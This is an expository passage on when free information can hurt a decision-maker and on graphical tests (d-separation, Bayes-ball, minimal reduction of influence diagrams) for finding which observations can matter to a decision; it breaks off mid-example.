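In the umbrella problem, the woman does slightly worse if she follows a 60%-accurate forecast than if she ignores it, so any chance that she will overreact and follow it is a reason not to listen. If the forecast is 80% accurate, she might still get confused and do the opposite of what it suggests, which would give her 51.2, but she should listen as long as the probability of this is below about 32%.

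### Agents that weigh risk

The smoker and Ulysses both expect to do something they now regard as a mistake. This is harder to say of an agent who avoids information because of her attitude to risk.

Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which a rational agent can give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. Her agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Someone who maximises expected utility would use the probability itself as the weight. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4. The agent therefore values a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads at 2.5, even if her utility is linear in money.

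*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses the function x² to show how this leads an agent to avoid information. In its example, the agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and has to choose between two prize schemes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scheme | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky scheme | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

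With utility linear in money, the safe scheme is worth 1,000 to her. The risky one is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she prefers the safe one. Suppose she could find out for free whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it isn't, the schemes are equally good. If it is, her chance of winning $2,000 under the risky scheme is 10/11, so that scheme is worth about 1,653 to her and she will choose it. Finding out is therefore equivalent to choosing the risky scheme now, and she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

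Many people have preferences that lead to the same problem, so it is not clearly an argument against Buchak's theory. If tickets 12–100 won nothing under either scheme, the risky scheme would be worth 20 to her and the safe one 12.1, so she would switch to the risky one. The economist Maurice Allais claimed in 1953 that many people choose this way and are reasonable to do so. No utility function can make both choices maximise expected utility, because the prizes for tickets 12–100 are the same under both schemes and so should not affect which is better.

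Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, traces the avoidance to the risk of misleading evidence, which may be true but leads to a worse choice. For an agent who maximises expected utility, the chance of a better choice always makes up for this risk, but for Buchak's agent it may not. Buchak concludes that practical and epistemic goals can conflict, so avoiding evidence may be sensible in practice even though it is not the way to learn the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this separation. They argue that if agents may weigh risk as Buchak's agent does, then even one who cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs will sometimes do best to avoid evidence. They leave open whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the theory.

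One reply is that the agent should make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. If she decides to take the safe scheme whatever she learns, and can trust herself to do so, looking does her no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow assume instead that the agent predicts what she will later want and takes it as given, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. On that assumption, they report, Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that Good's result fails in any theory that permits violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, this principle requires that if you would prefer one option to another after learning that some claim is true, and also after learning that it is false, you should prefer that option now.

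A drawback of resolute choice is that someone who has learned that her ticket is among the first 11 must take the safe scheme only because she planned to, even though the risky one now seems far better to her. If carrying out such a plan is irrational, the policy proof shows only that a good policy exists, not that a rational agent can follow it.

### Agents with imprecise probabilities

When an agent has too little evidence to settle on a single probability, we can represent her beliefs by a set of probability distributions. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

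Take the light that comes on when two coins match, and suppose the first coin is fair but the second has an unknown bias. The agent can choose a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin lands heads. Every distribution in her set gives heads a probability of 0.5, so she takes the bet. If she sees that the light is on, however, she knows the fair coin shows heads only if the second coin does too. The probability of heads is now the second coin's bias towards heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected utility drops to 0, so she takes the 0.4. The same happens if the light is off. She knows in advance that looking at the light will make her give up a bet worth 0.5 for a sure 0.4, so she would pay up to 0.1 not to see it.

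Statisticians call this widening of a probability dilation. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent can avoid dilation by ignoring information, even information relevant to what she is trying to predict. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld show in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that agents with imprecise probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence.

The cautious rule also fits how many people bet. Pettigrew discusses an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on "yellow or black", which has a known probability of 2/3, to a bet on "yellow or red", whose probability could be between 1/3 and 1. Suppose someone who follows the cautious rule could first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, red has a probability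 of at least 1/3, whereas black may have no chance, so she switches to "yellow or red". Looking first thus leaves her with the bet she originally liked less.

As with attitudes to risk, she could avoid the loss by committing to a policy. It would also help to use a more permissive rule that lets her choose any option that is best under at least one distribution in her set. After seeing the light, she could then keep the bet on the fair coin, which is still best under many of those distributions. But the rule would also let her switch to the 0.4, so it allows her to use the information safely without guaranteeing that she will.

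### Choices that are evidence

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose she is right 99% of the time.

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so an evidential agent takes one box and expects $990,000. Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it can cause. The choice can't change what is already in the box, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

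Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer. An evidential agent who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, since she then knows what the opaque box contains and taking the other box adds $1,000. But taking both boxes is strong evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty. If she looks, she expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. If she doesn't look, she expects $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid a free look.

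A causal agent takes both boxes with or without looking, so looking neither helps nor harms her. Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general, as long as the observation doesn't change the utility of the outcomes and tells the agent only which state she is in, not how likely each consequence of an act is in that state.

In 1990, Patrick Maher found an exception that arises when looking is itself a symptom of something. Suppose half of all people carry a gene that makes them curious. Of those who look at a certain blank card, 90% carry the gene, and of those who don't, 10% do. Everyone can then take a bet that pays 1 to carriers and takes 2 from everyone else. Looking can't change anyone's genes, so a causal agent who is deciding whether to look puts her chance of carrying the gene at 0.5, which makes the bet worth −0.5. But once she has looked, she will put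 that chance at 0.9 and accept the bet. She will decline it if she doesn't look, so she prefers not to look. According to Maher, causal decision theory never advises against free observations if the agent can control her future choices, and here she could resolve to decline the bet.

Pettigrew presents a more general result that Michael Nielsen proved in 2024. It covers theories in which an agent evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it and revising her probabilities. Under these theories, free information has non-negative value in every decision problem if and only if two conditions hold. The agent must learn by Bayes' rule, and when she supposes an act, she must move the probability of each possible world to worlds where she performs it, in proportions that don't depend on her probabilities. Some versions of causal decision theory meet the second condition, but evidential decision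 theory doesn't. Nielsen judges each later choice by the beliefs the agent will have when she makes it. Pettigrew thinks the agent should judge it by the beliefs she has before she gets the information, and he describes cases in which this reverses the verdict.

An evidential agent can also reply that looking does no harm in itself. If she could commit to taking only the opaque box whatever she saw in it, she would still expect $990,000. She avoids looking because she knows she won't keep to this policy, which would require her to leave $1,000 that she can see.

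Influence diagrams can't settle this dispute, because drawing one requires taking a side. If we draw no arrow from the decision to the contents of the opaque box, the agent's best policy is to take both boxes, and looking inside the box first has zero value. If we draw the arrow because the predictor foresees the final choice, then letting the agent look first would add a link from the contents back to the decision. This would complete a cycle, so the value of information is undefined.

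### Messages that don't match what happened

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent knows which observation she has made and what she would have observed in other circumstances. Pettigrew gives an example in which she gets this wrong. A man has a handkerchief in his pocket that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. When asked, he answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can take a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, she expects to lose 1/3, so she declines.

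Suppose she asks and updates only on the literal content of the answer. Either answer leaves two colours that seem equally likely, one of which is teal, so the gamble seems worth 0.5 and she always accepts it. Asking therefore leaves her worse off by 1/3 on average, even though every answer is true.

If she knew how the man chose his answers, she would realise that "teal or ochre" means the handkerchief is ochre, and she would decline. She would accept only after hearing "rose or teal", and asking would be worth 1/3 to her. In an influence diagram, the observation O is the answer the man gives, and the probabilities P(o | q) describe when he gives it, so an agent who knows the model can't make this mistake.

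Real observers may not always be able to avoid it. Someone who glances at an unmarked clock learns roughly where the hand is, but she may not be able to tell exactly which positions her glance has ruled out. If so, she can't condition on having had that particular glance. Pettigrew reports that John Geanakoplos found weaker conditions in 1989 under which free evidence still can't hurt. The evidence must be true, the agent must be able to tell what she has learned, and any two things she might have learned must either be incompatible or one must imply the other. The handkerchief answers fail the last condition, because they overlap at teal and neither implies the other.

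Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". They think looking is rational only when it is a way to do this. Someone who takes the gamble whichever answer she hears hasn't made her choice depend on the colour of the handkerchief. Likewise, an evidential agent who looks into Newcomb's opaque box takes both boxes whatever she finds there.

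## One decision: a separation test that cannot be improved

Whether a forecast is material to the woman with the umbrella depends on its accuracy and on how much she dislikes carrying an umbrella. But if she can already see the weather, no forecast can help her, and we can prove this from the influence diagram without knowing the numbers. For diagrams with one decision, a single test finds every observation that we can prove immaterial from the graph alone.

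### The test

Let S be the set of the agent's other observations at D, and U_D the set of utility nodes downstream of D, meaning those that D can reach along the arrows. The observation O is nonrequisite if S and D together d-separate it from U_D:

O ⊥ U_D | S ∪ {D}.

Otherwise O is requisite. Everitt and colleagues prove that O is material for D in some model compatible with the graph if and only if O is requisite. They credit the test to Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon, who published it in 1998.

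In the umbrella diagram, the forecast is the only observation, so S is empty. The path O ← Q → U is open, so the forecast is requisite. Now suppose she can see the weather before she decides, which adds the arrow Q → D. Four paths then connect the forecast with the utility. Fixing D blocks O → D → U, and observing Q blocks both O ← Q → U and O ← Q → D → U. The remaining path, O → D ← Q → U, has a collider at D, which fixing D opens, but observing Q still blocks the path. The forecast is therefore nonrequisite. The weather is requisite because the arrow Q → U connects it to her utility.

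The test has to fix D because the path O → D → U would otherwise be open whenever the decision matters, and every observation would count as requisite. It considers only downstream utilities because the agent may care about things she can't change. Suppose a woman choosing between two hats to wear indoors also has a garden that needs rain. A forecast carries information about the garden, but her choice of hat can't affect the garden, so the forecast is nonrequisite.

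*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine learning system that recommends how many calories someone should eat to stay fit. The right amount depends on how active the person is, which the system can't observe. It has a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of the distance walked, based only on the step count. The step count is requisite, but the distance estimate is not, because it is connected with the person's activity only through the step count, which the system already has.

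To test a variable that the agent can't yet see, we first add a link from it to D, as before. The new link can't itself make the variable requisite, because any path that starts along it arrives at D, and then either D or another observation blocks the path. In the fitness example, the person's activity would be requisite if the system could observe it. The state of the person's gym clothes would be too, since dirty clothes are a sign of exercise that the step count may have missed.

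### Why a nonrequisite observation is never material

Suppose O is nonrequisite, and let s be the values of the other observations. With only one decision, the utilities that aren't downstream of D have the same expected sum c under every policy, so we can set them aside.

Now consider the expected sum of the downstream utilities when the agent has observed s and o and chooses d. Since S and D d-separate O from these utilities, their probabilities given s and d don't depend on o. Their expected sum doesn't depend on o either, so we can write it as f(d, s). The expected utility of a policy π is then

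EU(π) = c + Σ P(o, s) [Σ π(d | o, s) f(d, s)],

where the outer sum runs over o and s and the inner one over the choices d. For each s, let d*(s) be a choice that makes f(d, s) as large as possible. The inner sum is an average of the values f(d, s), so it can't exceed f(d*(s), s). An agent who always chooses d*(s) reaches this upper limit for every s and o, and her rule doesn't use O. She can follow the same rule without the link O → D, so O is immaterial.

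For example, if the woman sees that it is raining, f is 70 for taking her umbrella and 0 for leaving it, whatever the forecast was.

In their 2019 proof, Everitt and colleagues treat all the utilities, including the other ones, as independent of O given s and d. The test doesn't guarantee this, since a forecast is evidence about the garden whichever hat the woman wears. Their conclusion is still correct, because she can't affect the garden. Their 2021 version explicitly separates the two kinds of utility.

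The 2021 version also shows that an agent with one decision can ignore all her nonrequisite observations at once. This is not always true of immaterial observations. For example, the woman with two identical weather sensors can do without either one, but not both.

To see why nonrequisite observations are different, suppose O₁ and O₂ are both nonrequisite, but some path from a downstream utility to one of them is open given D and the remaining observations. Let O₁ be the first of the two that the path reaches. The stretch of the path up to O₁ doesn't pass through O₂, so observing O₂ as well can't block it. That stretch is therefore also open in the test for O₁, which contradicts O₁ being nonrequisite. The sensors aren't a counterexample, because both are requisite. Each has an open path to the utility through the weather, and the graph doesn't show that they are identical.

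### Why dependence is not enough

It is harder to prove that every requisite observation is material in some compatible model. By the completeness theorem for d-separation, if a set of variables fails to d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are dependent given that set in some compatible model. Applying this theorem to O and the utility is not enough, because O may be useless even if the utility depends on it.

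Suppose someone choosing between tea and coffee learns from a letter whether she has won a lottery. The letter can greatly change her expected utility, but by the same amount whichever drink she chooses, so it can't help her choose. She might learn from another letter whether the stake on a coin toss she has already agreed to bet on is 1 or 10. The distribution of her winnings depends on what she learns, but their average is zero either way. The 60%-accurate forecast changes how much the woman with the umbrella would gain or lose by leaving it at home, but never by enough to make that the better choice.

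Materiality is also less common than dependence. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Christopher Meek, who showed that variables that aren't d-separated are dependent for almost all choices of the probabilities. They suggest that one could probably adapt this result to the value of information. The umbrella problem is a counterexample to the most direct adaptation, because the forecast is requisite but immaterial at every accuracy between about 0.391 and 0.609, which is a substantial share of the possible models.

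An earlier attempt to prove completeness failed to close this gap. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013; originally 1999) calls an observation "required" for a decision if the optimal rule depends on it in some compatible model. If an observation isn't d-separated from a utility relevant to the decision, then in some compatible model the probabilities of the variables that determine this utility depend on the observation. From this, the paper concludes that the observation is required.

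Everitt and colleagues object that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the dependence might leave expected utility unchanged. Nielsen and Jensen also claim that one can choose a model in which the observation affects expected utility, but they support this only by generalising from a small example. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish the conclusion, because the lottery letter also affects expected utility and no optimal rule for choosing a drink needs it.

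Everitt and colleagues also find a mistake in the test itself. Nielsen and Jensen condition on everything the agent observes, including the observation being tested, O, but not on the decision, D. Taken literally, their test would rule out every observation, since conditioning on a variable blocks all paths that start from it. This may be only a slip of notation, because they do condition on D in the probabilities they write alongside the test. Replacing O with D in the conditioning set easily corrects it. The gap in the argument is more serious, because filling it requires a different proof.

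### Building a model in which the observation is material

The proof that works constructs a suitable model for every graph in which O is requisite. Such a graph has two paths that end at the same utility node U. The control path is a directed path D → … → U, and the info path runs from O to U and is open given D and the other observations. The info path can't pass through D. If it had an arrow out of D, conditioning on D would block it. If it had a collider at D, it would have to pass through another observation, and conditioning on that observation would block it.

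Suppose first that the info path has no colliders. It then either follows the arrows from O to U, or goes back from O to a common cause Q and forward from there to U. Let the node where the arrows start (O or Q) be a fair bit, and let the other nodes on the path before U copy it. The agent chooses a bit at D, and the nodes on the control path copy her choice until it reaches U. The utility is 1 if the two bits match and 0 otherwise. Every other variable is constant.

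An agent who sees O knows which bit to choose and gets a utility of 1. Her other observations can't help her, because none of them is on the info path or the control path. An observation on the info path would block it, and everything on the control path comes after her decision. Without O, she has an even chance of a match, so her expected utility is 0.5.

For the umbrella diagram, this construction gives a model where it rains on half of all days and the forecast is always right. The woman gets utility 1 if she carries her umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise.

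Copying doesn't work when the information path has a collider. Take the path O → W ← Q → U, where the agent sees O and W but not Q. If W copied Q, she wouldn't need O, and if W copied O, she would learn nothing about Q from either. Instead, let O and Q be independent fair bits, so that their four combinations are equally likely. Let W = O ⊕ Q, and let the utility be 1 if D = Q and 0 otherwise.

| O | Q | W = O ⊕ Q |
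|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent sees only O, two rows remain possible. Q is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so her expected utility is 0.5 whatever she chooses. The same is true if she sees only W. If she sees both, only one row remains, so she can calculate Q as O ⊕ W and get a utility of 1. Seeing either variable therefore raises her best attainable expected utility by 0.5 if she also sees the other, but doesn't raise it otherwise.

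Cryptographers use the same operation in the one-time pad, a code in which Q would be the message, O a random key and W the encrypted message.

The graph shows some of this. If the agent loses access to W, the collider closes, so O becomes nonrequisite and is immaterial in every compatible model. If she loses access to O instead, W remains requisite because of the path W ← Q → U. W is worthless without O in the exclusive-or model, but in another compatible model W could copy Q and be useful on its own.

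An info path can also contain several colliders with common causes between them, for example

O ← Q₀ → W₁ ← Q₁ → W₂ ← Q₂ → U,

where the agent sees O, W₁ and W₂. Let the three hidden variables be independent fair bits, and let O copy Q₀. Each collider is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, and the utility is 1 if D = Q₂. The agent can find the right bit by combining everything she sees:

O ⊕ W₁ ⊕ W₂ = Q₀ ⊕ (Q₀ ⊕ Q₁) ⊕ (Q₁ ⊕ Q₂) = Q₂.

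Every hidden bit except the last appears twice and cancels out, and this works for any number of colliders.

Without O, the agent knows only where neighbouring bits differ. If W₁ is 1 and W₂ is 0, for instance, the hidden bits are either 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0. In general, reversing every hidden bit leaves all the colliders unchanged. So whatever she sees, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and her expected utility is 0.5.

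Everitt and colleagues used the same construction in 2019 with the numbers −1 and 1 instead of bits, and multiplication instead of exclusive-or. In their version a mismatch gives −1, so the observation raises expected utility from 0 to 1.

A few complications remain in the general proof. If the agent observes a descendant of a collider but not the collider itself, the nodes between them copy the collider's bit. If the info path joins the control path before either reaches U, the node where they meet compares the two bits and passes on the result.

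Two colliders may also lead to the same observation. In the 2019 proof, this observation carries two bits, one from each collider. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues instead rerouted the info path through the point where the branches from the two colliders meet. Each rerouting reduces the number of colliders, so repeating it eventually leaves no overlapping branches.

Each requisite observation is material in at least one of these models, so any test that used only the graph and ruled out more observations would sometimes be wrong.

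### Bayes-ball

Checking every path by hand is impractical in a large diagram, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter 2013, originally 1998) gives an algorithm that tests all the observations together.

An imaginary ball starts at the utility nodes downstream of D and travels along arrows in either direction, ignoring the arrows into D. When several routes are open to it, it takes all of them. D and the agent's observations count as observed, and the ball moves by these rules:

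- From the utility nodes where it starts, it goes to all their parents.
- If it reaches an unobserved node from a child, it goes on to all the node's parents and children.
- If it reaches an unobserved node from a parent, it goes on to all the node's children.
- If it reaches an observed node from a parent, it bounces back to all the node's parents.
- If it reaches an observed node from a child, it stops.

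The algorithm keeps a list of remaining visits. It marks each node when it sends the ball to the node's parents or to its children, so it never does either twice. When the list is empty, the requisite observations are those the ball has visited.

In the umbrella diagram, the ball goes from U to D and Q. It stops at D but continues from Q to the forecast, which is therefore requisite. If the woman can see the weather, the ball stops at Q and never reaches the forecast. In the exclusive-or diagram, the ball goes from U to Q and from Q to W. The agent observes W, so the ball bounces back to W's parents and reaches O.

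The test for each observation uses a slightly different conditioning set, because the set leaves out that observation. One run is still enough for all the tests, because whether the ball reaches a node depends only on the other nodes along the way, not on whether the agent observes that node.

Shachter proves that the algorithm's running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows attached to the nodes that the ball marks. The running time is linear in the size of the diagram in the worst case, and shorter when most of the diagram is irrelevant to the decision.

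He also adds a rule for nodes whose values are fixed functions of their parents. If the ball reaches an unobserved node of this kind from a child, it moves only to the node's parents. With this rule, the algorithm can rule out observations that d-separation can't.

For example, suppose a traveller knows a price in dollars, which determines the price in euros at a fixed exchange rate. Her utility depends on the price in euros, which also appears on a smudged receipt she has. D-separation leaves an open path from the receipt through the price in euros to her utility. But if we mark the price in euros as a function of the price in dollars, the Bayes ball never reaches the receipt. This is consistent with the completeness theorem, which covers only tests that use the arrows alone.

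For agents who have several decisions and forget nothing, Shachter runs the algorithm backward from the last decision and keeps the marks from each stage. The whole run still takes linear time, about as long as the fastest earlier method took for each decision. Nielsen and Jensen found an example in which this version marks an observation that is irrelevant to the best rule for a decision. The algorithm keeps whatever an agent might need to calculate her expected utility, which can be more than she needs to choose well.

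Shachter's paper also claimed to correct an error in an algorithm that Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published in 1990. He withdrew this claim within about a week of presenting the paper. In *UAI paper correction*, Shachter (1998) explains that he hadn't looked at their article while writing his own, and that their algorithm was never meant to find all the information his finds.

### The completeness proofs of 2020 and 2021

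Everitt and colleagues describe their completeness proof, published in 2021, as the first correct one to their knowledge. They had posted a preprint in 2019, and they report that the result was discovered independently in two 2020 papers, one by Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim and the other by Lee and Bareinboim.

As stated, however, Lee and Bareinboim's theorem is about a slightly different question. They compare a policy with a version of it that drops an observation but makes each choice with the same probability as before. Suppose the woman follows a 60%-accurate forecast, which gives her an expected utility of 69.6 and means she carries her umbrella on 48% of days. If she carried it on a random 48% of days instead, she would get only 64.8, so the forecast makes a difference by this comparison. The forecast is still immaterial, because she can get 70 by always carrying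 the umbrella.

Lee and Bareinboim recognise that this comparison doesn't show whether an observation still matters once the agent has optimised her whole policy, and they treat that question separately. For a single decision, their graphical condition agrees with the test for requisite observations. With two decisions, an observation can meet their condition and still be immaterial in every compatible model. In the café example, the second friend's observation of the first friend's choice meets the condition, but he never needs it because they can agree on that choice in advance.

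## Several decisions with sufficient memory: removing information links one by one

When an agent has several decisions, the test for requisite observations still never rules out a material observation. But it misses some observations that are immaterial in every compatible model, because an observation can seem useful for a decision that serves no purpose. Nilsson and Lauritzen therefore remove nonrequisite links one at a time and test the others again after each removal. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that in soluble graphs, no test based on the graph alone can rule out more observations of chance nodes than this procedure.

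### Soluble graphs

A GP orders either a blood test or a scan for a patient who may have a serious disease. A surgeon then sees whether the result was positive and decides whether to operate. The doctors share a goal, so we can treat them as one agent with two decisions. Suppose the result slip doesn't name the test, and a positive blood test is strong evidence of the disease while a positive scan is only weak evidence. The surgeon then can't work out her best rule for when to operate without knowing which test the GP tends to order, so the graph is not soluble.

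To detect this from the arrows, van Merwijk and colleagues add a policy node to the graph for each decision. Its only arrow points to that decision, and its value is the rule that the agent follows there. Let S_i be the set of observations at a decision D_i, U_i the set of utility nodes downstream of it and Π_i its policy node. The graph is soluble if we can order its decisions as D_1, …, D_n so that, for every i and every j < i,

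Π_j ⊥ U_i | S_i ∪ {D_i}.

In other words, once we know what the agent sees and chooses at D_i, her rules for earlier decisions carry no further information about the utilities that D_i can affect.

In the medical example, let D be the GP's decision, R the test result, Q the disease and D' the surgeon's decision. The path

Π_D → D → R ← Q → U

has a collider at R. The surgeon sees R but no other node on the path, so the path is open and the order D, D' fails. The order D', D fails too, because the surgeon's rule affects U through her own decision, which the GP doesn't observe.

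If the slip names the test, the graph has a link D → D', and observing D blocks the path. The graph is then soluble, as long as the GP knew nothing about the patient when he chose the test. If he had already seen the patient's symptoms O, there would be another open path:

Π_D → D ← O ← Q → U.

Here D is a collider that the surgeon observes. If the GP orders scans only for patients with alarming symptoms, the word "scan" on the slip is itself evidence of those symptoms, but the surgeon can't tell this without knowing the GP's rule. If she also gets the patient's notes, she knows O, which blocks the path and makes the graph soluble again.

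With the notes and the name of the test, the surgeon knows everything the GP knew and did. The graph then satisfies the no-forgetting assumption, also called perfect recall, and any graph that satisfies it is soluble for the same reasons. Every path from an earlier policy node begins with the arrow into its decision. If the path then follows an arrow out of that decision, the decision blocks it, because the agent remembers what she chose. If it goes back to something she observed there, that observation blocks it, because she remembers it too.

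A graph can be soluble even if the agent forgets a great deal. Someone playing noughts and crosses against a machine that picks free squares at random doesn't have to remember her earlier moves, because she can see the board and her chance of winning depends only on the current position and later moves. Observing the board blocks every path from her earlier rules to the result.

Nilsson and Lauritzen's definition has no policy nodes and is slightly stricter. It requires the utilities downstream of D_i to be d-separated from the earlier decisions and from everything the agent observed when making them. Suppose two dice are rolled, two people each see a different die, and each bets on the total. Neither person's best rule depends on the other's, so the graph is soluble by the definition with policy nodes. It is not soluble by Nilsson and Lauritzen's definition, because each person's winnings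 depend on the die that only the other can see.

### Solving from the last decision backward

Solubility lets the agent optimise her decisions one at a time. Let D be the last decision in the ordering. As in the single-decision proof, let f(d, s) be the expected sum of the downstream utilities when she sees s at D and chooses d. Her earlier rules may affect how likely each situation s is and what she can expect from the other utilities. But the policy nodes for those rules are d-separated from the downstream utilities given s and d, so f(d, s) doesn't depend on them. In each situation, the choice with the largest f(d, s) is therefore best whatever her earlier rules were.

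She can now fix this rule, which turns D into a chance node with known probabilities. The decision before D becomes the last one, and she repeats the calculation until no decisions are left.

Some earlier rules never lead to certain situations, and f is undefined in a situation with zero probability. Nilsson and Lauritzen avoid this by calculating each rule as if the agent made all her other decisions uniformly at random, which gives every reachable situation a positive probability. They prove that a rule that is best when the other decisions are random is also best however those decisions are made.

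With two yes-or-no decisions and 16 possible situations at each, she only has to compare two choices in each of 32 situations, instead of searching through 2³² deterministic policies.

### Testing again after each removal

A harbour clerk reads the weather forecast (O) and decides which of two flags to fly (D). A skipper has read the same forecast and also sees the flag before she decides whether to sail (D'). They both want her trip to go well (U). The weather (Q) affects the forecast and the trip, but the flag affects the trip only through the skipper's decision. The arrows are Q → O, Q → U, O → D, O → D', D → D' and D' → U.

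The graph has three information links. The table gives the single-decision test result for each link, first in the original graph and then after removing one link.

| Information link | Original graph | After removing D → D' |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to clerk (O → D) | Requisite | Nonrequisite |
| Forecast to skipper (O → D') | Requisite | Requisite |
| Flag to skipper (D → D') | Nonrequisite | Removed |

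The flag is nonrequisite for the skipper because she has read the forecast. Fixing her own decision blocks the path D → D' → U, and observing the forecast blocks the other two paths, D ← O ← Q → U and D → D' ← O ← Q → U.

The forecast at first seems useful to the clerk, because the utility is downstream of his decision, through the skipper, and the path O ← Q → U is open. But once we remove the link from the flag to the skipper, the clerk's decision has no outgoing arrows. No utility is downstream of it, so nothing he observes can be requisite, and we can remove the link from the forecast to him. The skipper still needs the forecast, because the path O ← Q → U is still open for her.

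The general procedure is to remove one nonrequisite link, test the remaining links in the new graph, and repeat until every link left is requisite. The result is the minimal reduced graph, which van Merwijk and colleagues call the minimal d-reduction. With a forecast that is either wet or dry, the harbour problem has 4 × 16 = 64 deterministic policies in the original graph and 2 × 4 = 8 in the reduced one.

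### Why the removals are safe

No removal lowers attainable expected utility. Fixing every rule in an optimal policy for the current graph except the rule for D leaves a problem with a single decision. If the link O → D is nonrequisite, the proof for a single decision shows that some rule for D ignores O and does at least as well as the original. The agent can switch to that rule, which doesn't need the link.

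This doesn't yet prove that the forecast is immaterial to the clerk. Materiality depends on the effect of removing O → D from the original graph, where the skipper can still see the flag, but the procedure removes O → D only after removing the flag link. We can complete the proof by comparing three graphs: the original, the original without O → D, and the minimal reduced graph. Each later graph allows only policies that the one before it also allows, so the best attainable expected utility can't rise from one to the next. It is the same in the original and the reduced graph, so it must also be the same in the graph between them. The forecast is therefore immaterial to the clerk even when the skipper can see the flag.

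The agent can also give up all the removed links at once. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that if the original graph is soluble, so is the reduced one, and that any policy optimal in the reduced graph is also optimal in the original. The converse doesn't hold. For example, the clerk could fly a red flag after a bad forecast, and the skipper could stay in port whenever she saw red. This policy may also be optimal, although it uses both removed links.

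### Why the order doesn't matter

A nonrequisite link stays nonrequisite when we remove other nonrequisite links. If we remove a link into a different decision, the test for our link keeps the same conditioning set, and removing an arrow can't open a path. If we remove another nonrequisite link into the same decision, the conditioning set loses a variable, but our earlier argument that an agent can ignore all the nonrequisite observations at a decision together also shows that our link remains nonrequisite.

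Two people who remove nonrequisite links in different orders therefore reach the same graph. Suppose Alice stops while her graph still has links that Bob removed, and let L be the first of these that Bob removed. Every link Bob removed before L is also missing from Alice's graph. L was nonrequisite when Bob removed it, so it is also nonrequisite in Alice's graph, and she shouldn't have stopped.

The order does matter if we visit each decision only once. If we start with the clerk, the forecast is still requisite for him, so we keep its link, and we won't come back to him after removing the flag link. Nilsson and Lauritzen show that in a soluble graph, one pass from the last decision to the first is enough. This takes time at most proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

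They illustrate the method with a diagram that has four decisions. The fourth doesn't need a record of the first or the third, and the third doesn't need a record of the first. After removing these three links, their algorithm handles at most four variables together, compared with six for an earlier method applied to the full diagram. If every variable had ten values, its largest table would have ten thousand entries instead of a million.

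Removing nonrequisite links doesn't lower the best attainable expected utility even in graphs that aren't soluble, because the proof doesn't assume solubility. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) removes these links to simplify diagrams before looking for a policy. The simplification takes polynomial time, whereas the paper's algorithm for finding an optimal policy takes exponential time on many diagrams. The paper also deletes nodes that can no longer affect any utility, such as the clerk's flag.

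### The completeness theorem

Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that an observation is immaterial if the procedure removes its link. It took more than twenty years for anyone to prove that the remaining links can be material. The theorem of van Merwijk and colleagues covers both directions. If O is a chance node with a link to a decision D in a soluble graph, then O is material for D in some compatible model if and only if the minimal reduced graph still contains O → D.

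In the harbour graph, the link from the forecast to the skipper survives, so the forecast must be material to her in some compatible model. One such model gives the clerk only one flag, so he can't signal anything, and losing the forecast can lower the skipper's chance of a good trip. The forecast isn't material to her in a model where the clerk has two flags, because if she couldn't read it, he could use the flags to signal whether she should sail.

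Van Merwijk and colleagues added the test to PyCID, an open-source Python library for influence diagrams that could previously test only diagrams with a single decision. PyCID can also solve fully specified models, so an analyst can use the graph to discard observations before she has any numbers, then calculate the value of the rest once she has them.

### Why the single-decision construction fails

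To prove that each surviving link can be material, we have to build a model in which it is. The construction for a single decision doesn't always work when there are several. For example, it can fail in a game for two players who share a score.

A coin toss (O) picks one of two sealed envelopes, each of which contains a red or a black card. One player, the opener, sees the coin and chooses an envelope to open (D). Her partner, the guesser, sees the coin, the number on the opened envelope (V) and the card from it (B). The guesser then gives an answer (D'), and the score (U) may depend on the coin, the answer and the two cards (Q). The arrows are:

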